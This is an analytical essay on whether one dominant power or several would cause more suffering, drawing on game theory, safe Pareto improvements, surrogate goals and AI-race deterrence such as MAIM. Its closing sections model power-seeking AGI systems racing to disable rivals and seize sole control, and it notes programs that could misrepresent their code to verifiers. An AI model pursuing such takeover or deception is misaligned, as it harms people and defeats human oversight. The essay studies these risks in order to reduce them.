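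How much a power gains from harming a rival depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose each of *n* powers wants to be as far as possible ahead of the average of the others. One of them can spend one unit of its resources to destroy *e* units of a rival's. This reduces the average of its *n* − 1 rivals by *e*/(*n* − 1), so the attack improves its relative position if

$$e > n - 1$$

With two powers, any tactic that hurts the victim more than the attacker is worthwhile to the attacker. With ten, the tactic must hurt the victim more than nine times as much as it hurts the attacker, because the attacker also loses ground to the eight powers it leaves alone.

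Biologists have found a similar effect. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) use mathematical models to show that natural selection can favour extremely harmful behaviour in small populations. They call this behaviour selfish rather than spiteful because it is favoured for the direct benefit it brings to the individual doing the harm. But a large population doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) model behaviour that evolves together with the network of who interacts with whom, and find that harm can emerge even when it leaves the agent inflicting it worse off.

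The inequality applies only if powers care about their relative position. A power that just wants more resources has no reason to spend any on hurting others. But if two powers compete for permanent control of the future, relative position may be all that matters, so even a power that isn't spiteful may act as if it were.

Removing the last rival ends this incentive but not the preferences that competition has already produced. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent will usually try to preserve them. An AI system that developed a desire for revenge while competing with others might therefore keep it after winning, and could be as dangerous as a malevolent human ruler.

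### Competition that wears away concern for others

Competition can also cause suffering even when nobody wants to hurt anyone. In Tomasik's summary, Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how agents built purely to compete could displace human values such as fun, leisure and relationships. Bostrom suggests that only a singleton could prevent this, by controlling evolution. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) generalises the problem to arms races, overused commons and other situations in which people must sacrifice some of their values or lose to those who do. In an example that Sotala and Gloor take from it, almost everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to do so.

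Even a small difference in growth can shift most of the world's resources to one power if it lasts. Suppose two powers start out equal. One spends part of its income on the welfare of its digital workers and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other spends nothing on them and grows by 4 percent. The first power's share of the world's resources falls from half to about 28 percent after a century, and to less than 1 percent after five centuries. It could keep up by ending that spending, but then neither power would be looking after its workers. It could also keep its values if it accepted a small share and could defend it, but its rival would still control most of the world's resources.

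For this to happen, concern for others must be a competitive disadvantage. Happy workers might be more productive, in which case competition would improve their lives. Losing concern for others also doesn't create suffering by itself. Sotala and Gloor quote Bostrom's warning about the "gradual elimination of all forms of being worth caring about", but a world without conscious beings contains no suffering. For competition to lead to large-scale suffering, the most competitive minds would have to be conscious and miserable.

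In 2014, Bostrom imagined a world in which most minds are uploads (software copies of human brains) that work constantly, and pointed out that anxious or unhappy ones might be the most productive. Robin Hanson expects such minds to spend most of their time working but generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that their happiness would depend on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

West argues that people are "not evil, just lazy". Factory farming is common because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, so if growing meat from cells became cheaper, the desire for efficiency could end factory farming. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves in this way. West concedes that efficiency could still lead to massive suffering in the future. People have often accepted the suffering of others when it was profitable, as when ships carried close to 12 million Africans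 across the Atlantic into slavery. It is harder to say how much rivalry between states contributed to slavery or factory farming, because planters and farmers also compete within a single country.

Having fewer powers seems to help. Suppose each power has an independent 20 percent chance of being willing to sacrifice welfare for growth. The chance that at least one is willing, and puts pressure on the rest, is 89 percent with ten powers and 36 percent with two. Two powers may also find it easier to agree on minimum standards, as the experiments with firms suggest. A single power still has a 20 percent chance of being willing, but if it cares about welfare, no rival can force it to sacrifice it. It would still have to control competition among its own companies and factions. Forethought warns that evolutionary forces could determine the future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral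 view.

### Two strong powers or ten weak ones

Two evenly matched powers could still cause more suffering than ten weak ones, mainly through deliberate harm. Ten equal powers form 45 pairs, while two form only one. But each of the two is five times as large as each of the ten, so suppose it can inflict five times as much suffering. The two-power world then has more suffering on average only if its one pair is more than nine times as likely to resort to deliberate harm as any given pair among the ten.

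This is possible because some tactics benefit the attacker only when there are two powers. If the victim loses three times as much as the attacker, the attacker's relative position improves against a single rival but worsens among ten powers. If the victim loses 20 times as much, the attacker gains in both worlds, and the world of ten is more dangerous because it has 45 pairs of powers instead of one. The size of each power may also matter. If building the machinery for astronomical suffering takes a fifth of the world's resources, either of the two powers could build it alone, but none of the ten could.

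The two powers' equal strength also matters, because a clearly weaker power can expect to lose and has good reason to settle early. Equals can each expect to win, neither can force the other to stop, and nobody else is strong enough to intervene. A long stalemate would give both time to escalate from destroying armies to tormenting minds. This is conjecture about technology that nobody has built, though the incentive to harm a sole rival is well understood.

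### How likely is any of this?

Writers on s-risks give few numbers. Tomasik's personal estimate is a probability of about 70 percent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate leaves out happiness and the possibility of compromise between people with different values. It covers every source of suffering, including wildlife spread to other planets and simulations run for science. Tomasik thinks the largest source may be one nobody has imagined yet.

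Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as human extinction, while DiGiovanni considers the worst of them much less likely. These views may be compatible, because Sotala and Gloor include futures in which only a small fraction of a huge population suffers. Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) focuses on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable", which Baumann regards as not negligible, according to Rozas's *Review of the book*. These estimates don't show how much of the risk comes from conflict, but DiGiovanni expects the known causes of war between rational people to apply to superhuman AI systems as well.

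The expected suffering from such outcomes could be enormous even if, as some would object, they require many unlikely steps. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that digital minds can suffer, a 50 percent chance that civilisation expands into space, a 10 percent chance that a great conflict then breaks out, and a 1 percent chance that somebody in it creates suffering on an astronomical scale. The chance of all four is 1 in 4,000. If 10^22 minds would suffer, the expected number is 2.5 × 10^18, which is hundreds of millions of times the present human population. But the result depends almost entirely on guesses, and some people reasonably refuse to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

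Powerful actors have good reason to avoid carrying out threats and fighting total wars, since both leave every party worse off than a deal would have. These outcomes can still happen, because a threat can be worth making even if it usually fails, and a spiteful agent doesn't see the harm as a loss. Actors have much less reason to prevent suffering that arises as a by-product or from the erosion of concern, because preventing it costs money.

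Sotala and Gloor also report Carl Shulman's argument that happiness will probably outweigh suffering. Civilisations might devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible per unit of energy. Even a slight preference for pleasure would probably be enough for happiness to outweigh suffering, unless a singleton without compassion prevented anyone from producing pleasure this way. But the same technology would let extortionists produce suffering just as efficiently, and happiness elsewhere would not help their victims.

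## Keeping peace among several powers

Reducing the number of powers gains little if several of them can reliably avoid costly conflict. To do that, they must address each reason rational powers fight, since addressing one may not resolve the others. For example, inspectors can show a government how strong its rival is but can't make the rival keep a promise. Many newer proposals are meant for AI systems, which may be able to reveal how they reach decisions, or make binding commitments, in ways that people cannot.

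### Inspection and limits on arms

Inspection reduces the private information that can lead to war. In the earlier example, A's demand carried a 30 percent risk of war because A didn't know whether B was tough or reluctant. Inspectors could have removed that risk by finding out which B was.

Arms control can avert a preventive war by limiting the shift in power. In the earlier example, A attacks now because its chance of winning will fall from 80 to 30 percent, and B can't credibly promise to be generous later. If war costs each side 0.1, fighting now is worth 1.5 to A. The best credible peace is worth 1.1 + *p*′, where *p*′ is A's later chance of winning, so A prefers to wait if

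$$1.1 + p' > 1.5$$

B can therefore keep growing as long as it accepts limits that keep A's later chance just above 40 percent. It then gets almost 0.5 from peace instead of 0.3 from war.

B would do better still if it signed the treaty and armed in secret. Inspectors would have to catch B before A's chances of winning a war dropped. Detection may be much harder with AI than with missiles, because a program is easy to copy and an improved version can look the same from outside.

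### Programs that read each other's code

Two powers that could read each other's decision procedures would not have to wait for a violation. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In the version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Arms races often have this structure. If the two sides play only once and neither can see what the other will do, both defect.

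In Tennenholtz's version, each side submits a computer program that reads the other's code and then chooses. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so both cooperate and each side gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 2. Neither side can gain by switching, so the two programs form a "program equilibrium". This solves the commitment problem because A can't break its promise without changing its program, and B's program reacts to the change before A can profit from it.

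Requiring identical code is fragile, since two programs that differ by a comma would defect against each other. A later program called DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none up to a certain length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain that a theorem in logic implies that two copies of DupocBot will both find the proof if the length limit is high enough, even though each has to prove that the other cooperates before it cooperates itself. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because the proof system only proves true statements.

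Duclaux and colleagues also found that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot can't cooperate with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. A power that cooperates by default could therefore lose to one that first demands proof that others will cooperate.

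All of this assumes that the code a power shows is the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices of program) are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. Testing a program can't replace reading it, because a program can pass every test and still behave differently in other situations. Partial transparency may still help, and in their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more of it led to more cooperation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in this setting, but the programs in its games receive their opponents' actual source code, so it doesn't address the verification problem that real powers would face.

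According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, transparency can also make conflict more likely, because rivals can verify aggressive commitments as well as cooperative ones. In the game of Chicken, for example, showing the other driver a program that never yields is like throwing away the steering wheel.

### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

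A power may have good reasons not to let a rival inspect its military. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could prove its army is strong by admitting inspectors, who would also learn which of two places is its weak point. As long as the rival has to guess, it won't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. The strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, and if the rival thinks the country is probably weak, it demands too much and they go to war.

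In the earlier example, a tough B gets 0.3 whether it fights or accepts A's demand for 0.7. It gains nothing by proving its strength, so it will refuse inspection if there is even a small danger in it. A loses, because it gets 0.5 from war instead of 0.7.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose information only to a program that has committed to use it as agreed. For example, B's program would reveal B's strength if A's program had committed to leave the weak point alone and ask for only 0.6. Both sides would be 0.1 better off than in a war. If A submitted a different program, B's would reveal nothing and punish A. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, in which each side gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it.

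They present this as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and note that the systems of 2023 had no such abilities. The theorem also shows only that good equilibria exist. There are usually many, each better for some powers than for others, so even powers that can reveal and promise anything may fail to agree on one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Clifton and colleagues point out that commitment and disclosure alone can't prevent miscoordination. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that deals with this problem without settling who should get what. It changes the game so that every side does at least as well as it would have without the agreement, no matter how the original game would have turned out.

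In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. By default, each commission raises an army, because an unarmed country would invite an invasion. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only their leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

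| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions count it | Without armies, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. The agreement changes the outcome only if they would have gone to war, in which case each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The countries don't have to predict what the commissions will do or agree on a fair division of the desert. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, both demand it one time in 16, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

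The commissions must really act as if a clash were terrible. If they went by the real payoffs, demanding the desert without an army would always be better than yielding, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that expected to get the whole desert under the old rules would then refuse to sign. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. This brings back the problem of verification. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements that rely on promises others can check afterwards, which requires less openness than letting others read code in advance. But checking afterwards won't deter a power that can destroy its victim by breaking its promise.

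The desert example works because a harmless version of the dispute happens to be available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how players could create one with payments. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome gives them a combined 6. The drivers commit in advance not to crash and to let private notes, on which each writes "dare" or "swerve", decide what each receives. If both write "dare", they pay an outsider a total of 24, which leaves each with −9, as in a crash. Before writing the notes, they sell the outsider the right to this payment and share the proceeds. An outsider who thinks each driver has a one in six chance of writing "dare" would pay up to 2/3 for this right. At that price, the drivers' combined payoff would rise from 5⅓ to 6 on average.

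Such a contract would replace a war with a fine. But it needs an outsider who can collect the fine, and by definition nobody can easily coerce a power. It also works only if the powers can give up something they value as much as what a war would destroy.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When players could pay each other, safe improvements were available much more often and raised the players' payoffs more than under earlier methods. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they could bargain over how to divide the gains.

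*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer with programs that renegotiate when their original demands would lead to a wasteful outcome. Under mild conditions on what the players believe, each prefers to use such a program. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, even if they never agree on a particular improvement. In the earlier game of Chicken, that is −1, the payoff for yielding alone, instead of −10 for a crash. Renegotiation guarantees nothing more, so a power may still lose nearly everything it was bargaining for, but the guarantee provides most of what matters to someone who mainly wants to prevent the crash.

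### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is something an agent decides to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published and named it in 2017. Safe Pareto improvements are a more general and formal version of this idea.

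Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests that an agent that fears death threats could start to care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so this surrogate goal wouldn't interfere with the agent's ordinary plans. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere, and if the agent refused to give in, would make it instead of killing anyone. A power that cares about digital minds could likewise adopt a surrogate goal to deflect threats to create miserable ones.

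The agent can still lose resources to extortion, since it has to take threats against the sphere as seriously as it took threats against its life. Surrogate goals can therefore reduce the suffering that conflict causes, even if they don't reduce the number of conflicts. The extortionist must also believe that the agent's new concern is real. Baumann notes that once the agent has changed its goals, it has a reason to keep the sphere secret or replace it with another surrogate. The agent should therefore announce the change beforehand and commit not to repeat it. A developer could avoid some of these problems by building the surrogate goal into an AI system from the start.

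Threatening the surrogate goal should be about as attractive as threatening the original goal. If it is less attractive, extortionists may punish agents for adopting the surrogate by targeting what the agents originally cared about. If it is more attractive, there will be more extortion. The balance could shift over time, for example if new mining technology made platinum cheap. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

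### Training systems that can bargain with each other

Developers could also try to prevent incompatible demands before their AI systems negotiate with real stakes. Torges doubts that developers could agree directly on how their systems will judge fairness, because a trained system may contain such standards only implicitly. But they could agree on the rewards and environments they use in training, on guidelines for high-stakes negotiations, or on a shared module that does the bargaining. They could also have their systems negotiate with one another in joint training or tournaments, where incompatible demands would only lose them points.

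Torges thinks developers may find it easier to reach such an agreement now than their systems would later, because they don't yet know which standard of fairness will favour them but do know that a catastrophe would hurt them all. The agreement would also largely enforce itself, since a developer that switched to an incompatible standard would hurt itself as well. This seems right for an agreement on how to bargain, but it would not be true of a promise to stop arming, which a developer could gain by breaking.

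If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice of standards. In a close race, they may all fix their standards before seeing each other's. If they release a series of improved systems, each may hold out for its favourite standard in the hope that the others will give in next time. Torges also warns that even identical training procedures can produce incompatible systems because of random differences at the start.

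A race can also discourage developers from adopting these tools, because rivals can catch up during the time it takes to make a system transparent. Clifton and colleagues add that AI systems may lock in designs that can never support credible promises or disclosure. The tools would then not help even after the race ended.

### The value handshake

Rivals could also agree to merge into a single power, making a multipolar world unipolar. Some writers on AI describe a "value handshake", in which rivals build a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals and hand their power over to it. Neither rival can then gain by breaking the deal, because neither is still an independent power. Developers could aim for a similar compromise by building one system together from the start.

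Suppose the successor maximises a weighted sum of how good an outcome is for A and for B:

$$w\,U_A + (1-w)\,U_B$$

If A would have had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the founders might give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. But if each side values every additional bit of the prize equally, the successor will give the entire prize to A, because each bit adds more to the weighted total when A receives it. If each side's utility is instead the logarithm of its share, so that additional resources matter less the more it already has, A gets 60 percent and B gets 40. The founders therefore have to agree on both the weights and how to measure what an outcome is worth to each side, and both sides have reason to misrepresent their values.

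The handover is dangerous too. Suppose A and B agree to split the prize 60 to 40 in A's favor, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize in a war. If B disarms first and A's chance of winning rises above 70 percent, A would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. The two would therefore have to disarm in small alternating steps, checking that neither had hidden reserves and that the successor had the goal they agreed on.

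### More parties to satisfy

With three or more powers, the ability to make binding promises can also help aggressors. The peaceful division of a good in Gallop's model depends on powers being unable to promise a partner part of the spoils. If A and B could make binding promises, they could agree to take C's share and split it. This could happen even in a program equilibrium, which ensures only that no power gains by changing its program alone. Two powers might still gain by changing theirs together.

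Surrogate goals also become harder to use. If a family cares about Alice's life, a threat to kill her puts pressure on all of them. But if each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, and Alice's is to prevent a platinum sphere from being made, a threat to make the sphere affects only Alice, so an extortionist may go back to threatening her life. Baumann concludes that agents would need to coordinate how they match surrogates to goals, but some might gain by choosing a different surrogate from the one assigned to them.

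Compatible training may work better when there are many developers. Torges expects that adding another developer to such an agreement would take very little extra effort, while a joint system would get harder to organise more quickly as developers joined. If a value handshake is like a joint system in this respect, rivals are most likely to manage one when there are already only a few of them.

### How much conflict is left to prevent

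Suppose these methods prevent a fraction *r* of the suffering that conflict would otherwise cause among several powers. In the earlier notation, efforts to bring about a single power then reduce expected suffering only if

$$\delta\,[(1-r)\,C_m - C_u + (N_m - N_u)] > \Delta T$$

By ending conflict, a single power can prevent at most (1 − *r*)*C<sub>m</sub>*, the suffering that remains after these methods are used. In the earlier example, conflict among several powers caused 10 units of suffering, so raising the probability of a single power by 10 percentage points prevented 1 unit on average. If these methods prevent 80 percent of that suffering, the same increase prevents only 0.2 units. A struggle for supremacy that adds 0.5 units would then do more harm than good, though it would have reduced suffering overall in the earlier example.

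The fraction *r* has to measure suffering, not the number of conflicts. If a treaty prevents 99 border wars but not the one conflict in which someone torments digital minds, *r* is close to zero. It could even be negative if transparency mainly helps powers make credible threats. If the methods become reliable only after a dangerous early period, a single power would have to form even earlier to prevent that period's conflicts, which would leave less time for it to form peacefully.

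## The dangers of moving towards a single power

The world could end up with a single power in three ways. One power might outgrow its rivals until they can no longer resist it, one might defeat the others, or the powers might merge by agreement. How much suffering the transition causes depends heavily on which of these happens, and that suffering counts against a single power even if there would be no war under it.

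### Outgrowing rivals

A power can outgrow its rivals peacefully if it does so slowly. If two powers start out equal, and one grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the first needs about 35 years to become ten times as strong. That leaves decades to renegotiate borders and treaties in small steps. If one power quadruples its strength every year while the other doubles, the same gap opens in a little over three years.

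Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains how a state might get one by being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state could use its first system to build better ones, improve its cyber attacks and defences, plan battles and speed up military research. These gains would only need to be decisive in combination.

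In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a rival that has a well-protected nuclear arsenal. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. If the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there is still an 87 percent chance that at least one gets through. The chances may not be independent, since one flaw in the command system could disable the whole arsenal, but the attacker would have to be very sure that it had found such a flaw.

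Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubts that there will be a sudden leap. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields much later than others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the goods. If he is right, there will be no single moment when anyone can gain complete dominance.

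But leaders may act on mistaken beliefs. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could lead to a preventive attack. Even if its rival has threatened nobody, the state that expects to fall behind is then in the same position as the declining power that attacks because it cannot trust any later peace.

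Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would reduce the danger. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Suppose the risk of war is 2 percent a month. The total risk is then about 52 percent over three years, but only about 22 percent if a faster race lasts one year. If haste triples the monthly risk, the total for that one year rises to about 52 percent. Kreps is therefore right only if speed shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the monthly risk.

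### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage it instead of going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this possibility. The system is named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable any project that aims at dominance. They would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this response, none attempts to take the lead.

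IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims in this proposal. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because rivals will threaten or attack its projects. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together, each able to sabotage the other. States may well be tempted to use sabotage even if a world that relies on it is very dangerous.

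The descriptive claim has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and neither Iran nor North Korea could do comparable damage to the United States. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. We can infer little from these cases about whether one nuclear-armed great power would risk attacking another's most valuable industry.

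Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised MAIM soon after its publication. As Mazarr summarises their objections, the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack. And a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the strike, so each state has a reason to hurry.

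MAIM also requires each side to know how far the other has got, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival's project is about to give it a decisive advantage. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the danger is real and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. When they do raise it, the chance that the danger is real is

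$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

Suppose also that falling under the rival's control would do the state 100 units of harm, that attacking would do it 10, and that an attack would stop a dangerous project half the time. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20 percent. The state therefore attacks when it hears the alarm, even though two out of three alarms are false. This is a reasonable decision given what the state knows, and in this example only better information would make it wait.

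Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would not prevent retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the balance could become even more dangerous over time. If AI projects become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, threatening them with missiles will be the only way left to stop them.

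Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that superpowers will be tempted to sabotage rivals with or without a doctrine, and they propose measures to make deterrence more stable. This is a good defence of the claim that superpowers would behave this way. It is weaker support for the claim that they should rely on deterrence, because the measures would still have to solve the problem of false alarms.

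Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather better intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and spread out and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack.

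The choice between MAIM and resilience depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If Fearon and Mazarr are right that it is impossible or very slow to achieve, protecting the data centres removes a reason for war and has no downside. If they are wrong, protecting the data centres also protects the project that is about to give one state control over all the others.

### Root's model of the race

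*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the competition worse.

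Players who meet again can usually reward cooperation and punish betrayal, so it is surprising that repeated play makes things worse. This may be because a player who gets a wonder weapon, or strikes first, no longer has to fear punishment in later rounds. Fearon's two gunslingers have the same problem.

In the last version, Root adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. These dangers can make cooperation possible. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other side does. If every defection also creates a shared danger that lowers each side's payoff by more than 1, both do better by cooperating.

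So the two countries may be able to restrain themselves without trusting each other, if each believes at the time that its own sabotage or haste would endanger it. A government that considers the shared danger remote, or thinks only its rival would cause an accident, still has its original incentives to sabotage or rush.

### Striking before rivals can defend themselves

The leading power may also have a reason to attack, since its lead might not last. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this possibility in a draft paper on the "polarity problem". They ask how likely it is that a single AI system will control the future if at least one power-seeking AGI exists. To answer this, they use the Lag-Attack-Defense model, which compares how long two systems take to do certain things.

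The first system begins its takeoff, the period in which it becomes able to attack or defend, and the second begins its own after a lag (LT). Takeoff takes both of them the same time (TT). The first system then needs an attack time (AT) to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the other, and the second needs a defence time (DT) to protect itself. The first system wins if its attack comes before the defence is ready:

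$$TT + AT < LT + TT + DT$$

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out:

$$AT < LT + DT$$

Even if an attack takes longer to prepare than a defence, the first system can win if the second is far enough behind. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the second system starts 51 days late. The attack arrives one day before the defence is ready. If both systems had fewer resources, so that attack and defence each took 50 percent longer, then with the same lag the attack would arrive on day 150 and the defence would be ready on day 126, so the second system would survive.

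Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as normally distributed. The table gives the mean of each, followed by its standard deviation. The unit could be days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of a single power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

In the first case, the attack is over long before the second system finishes its takeoff. In the second, the defence is usually ready after 18 days and the attack only after 30. These results are clear-cut partly because the standard deviations are small. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time in the second case are 10 instead of 3, the probability of a single power rises from 0.3 percent to about 20 percent. The larger standard deviations seem more reasonable, since nobody has observed one AGI attacking another.

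The model rests on eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in later versions and discuss what might happen without the others.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The first system can only attack and the second can only defend | The leader still usually attacks, and the laggard rarely does |
| Each acts as soon as it can | A system attacks only if it expects to gain |
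| Each knows which of them is ahead | Uncertainty makes defence more attractive |
| There are only two systems | More rivals make victory less likely and defence more attractive |
| An attack succeeds if, and only if, no defence is ready | Relative strength can also decide the outcome |
| They interact only once | A series of encounters can decide the outcome |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen to do | The leader has to consider how its attack affects the other's decision to defend |
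| They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining | Gains from trade can make peace worthwhile |

Despite the result about takeoff time, the speed of AI progress may still affect the number of powers. A system that is more capable at the end of its takeoff may attack and defend faster. The two takeoff times also no longer cancel out if they differ, as they might if one AI system has additional safety constraints and takes longer.

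Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters too. In his example, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which progress is much faster. A project with a six-month lead becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. The leader could then have a decisive strategic advantage. The simple Lag-Attack-Defense model doesn't capture this because it leaves out relative strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter again if the model included it.

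Whether the leader attacks also depends on what it would have left if the attack failed. Suppose it values victory at 1 and peaceful coexistence at 0.5. If a failed attack leaves it with 0.4, it will attack whenever its chance of success exceeds one in six. If a failed attack leaves it with nothing, its chance must exceed one in two. Retaliation or the loss of trade could therefore deter an attack that would probably fail, but not one almost certain to succeed.

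Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect. A system that may be behind risks being attacked while it prepares its own attack, so it has more reason to defend itself first. Additional rivals also discourage attack. If the leader has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of four rivals, its chance of defeating all of them is only 66 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AI systems to know less about their rivals' abilities, which seems to contradict the case for observation under MAIM, since supporters of deterrence want states to know more. Both views can be right, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that bargaining is impossible. Knowing a rival's strength helps a power choose an offer the rival will accept, but if no deal is possible, it only helps the power decide whether to attack.

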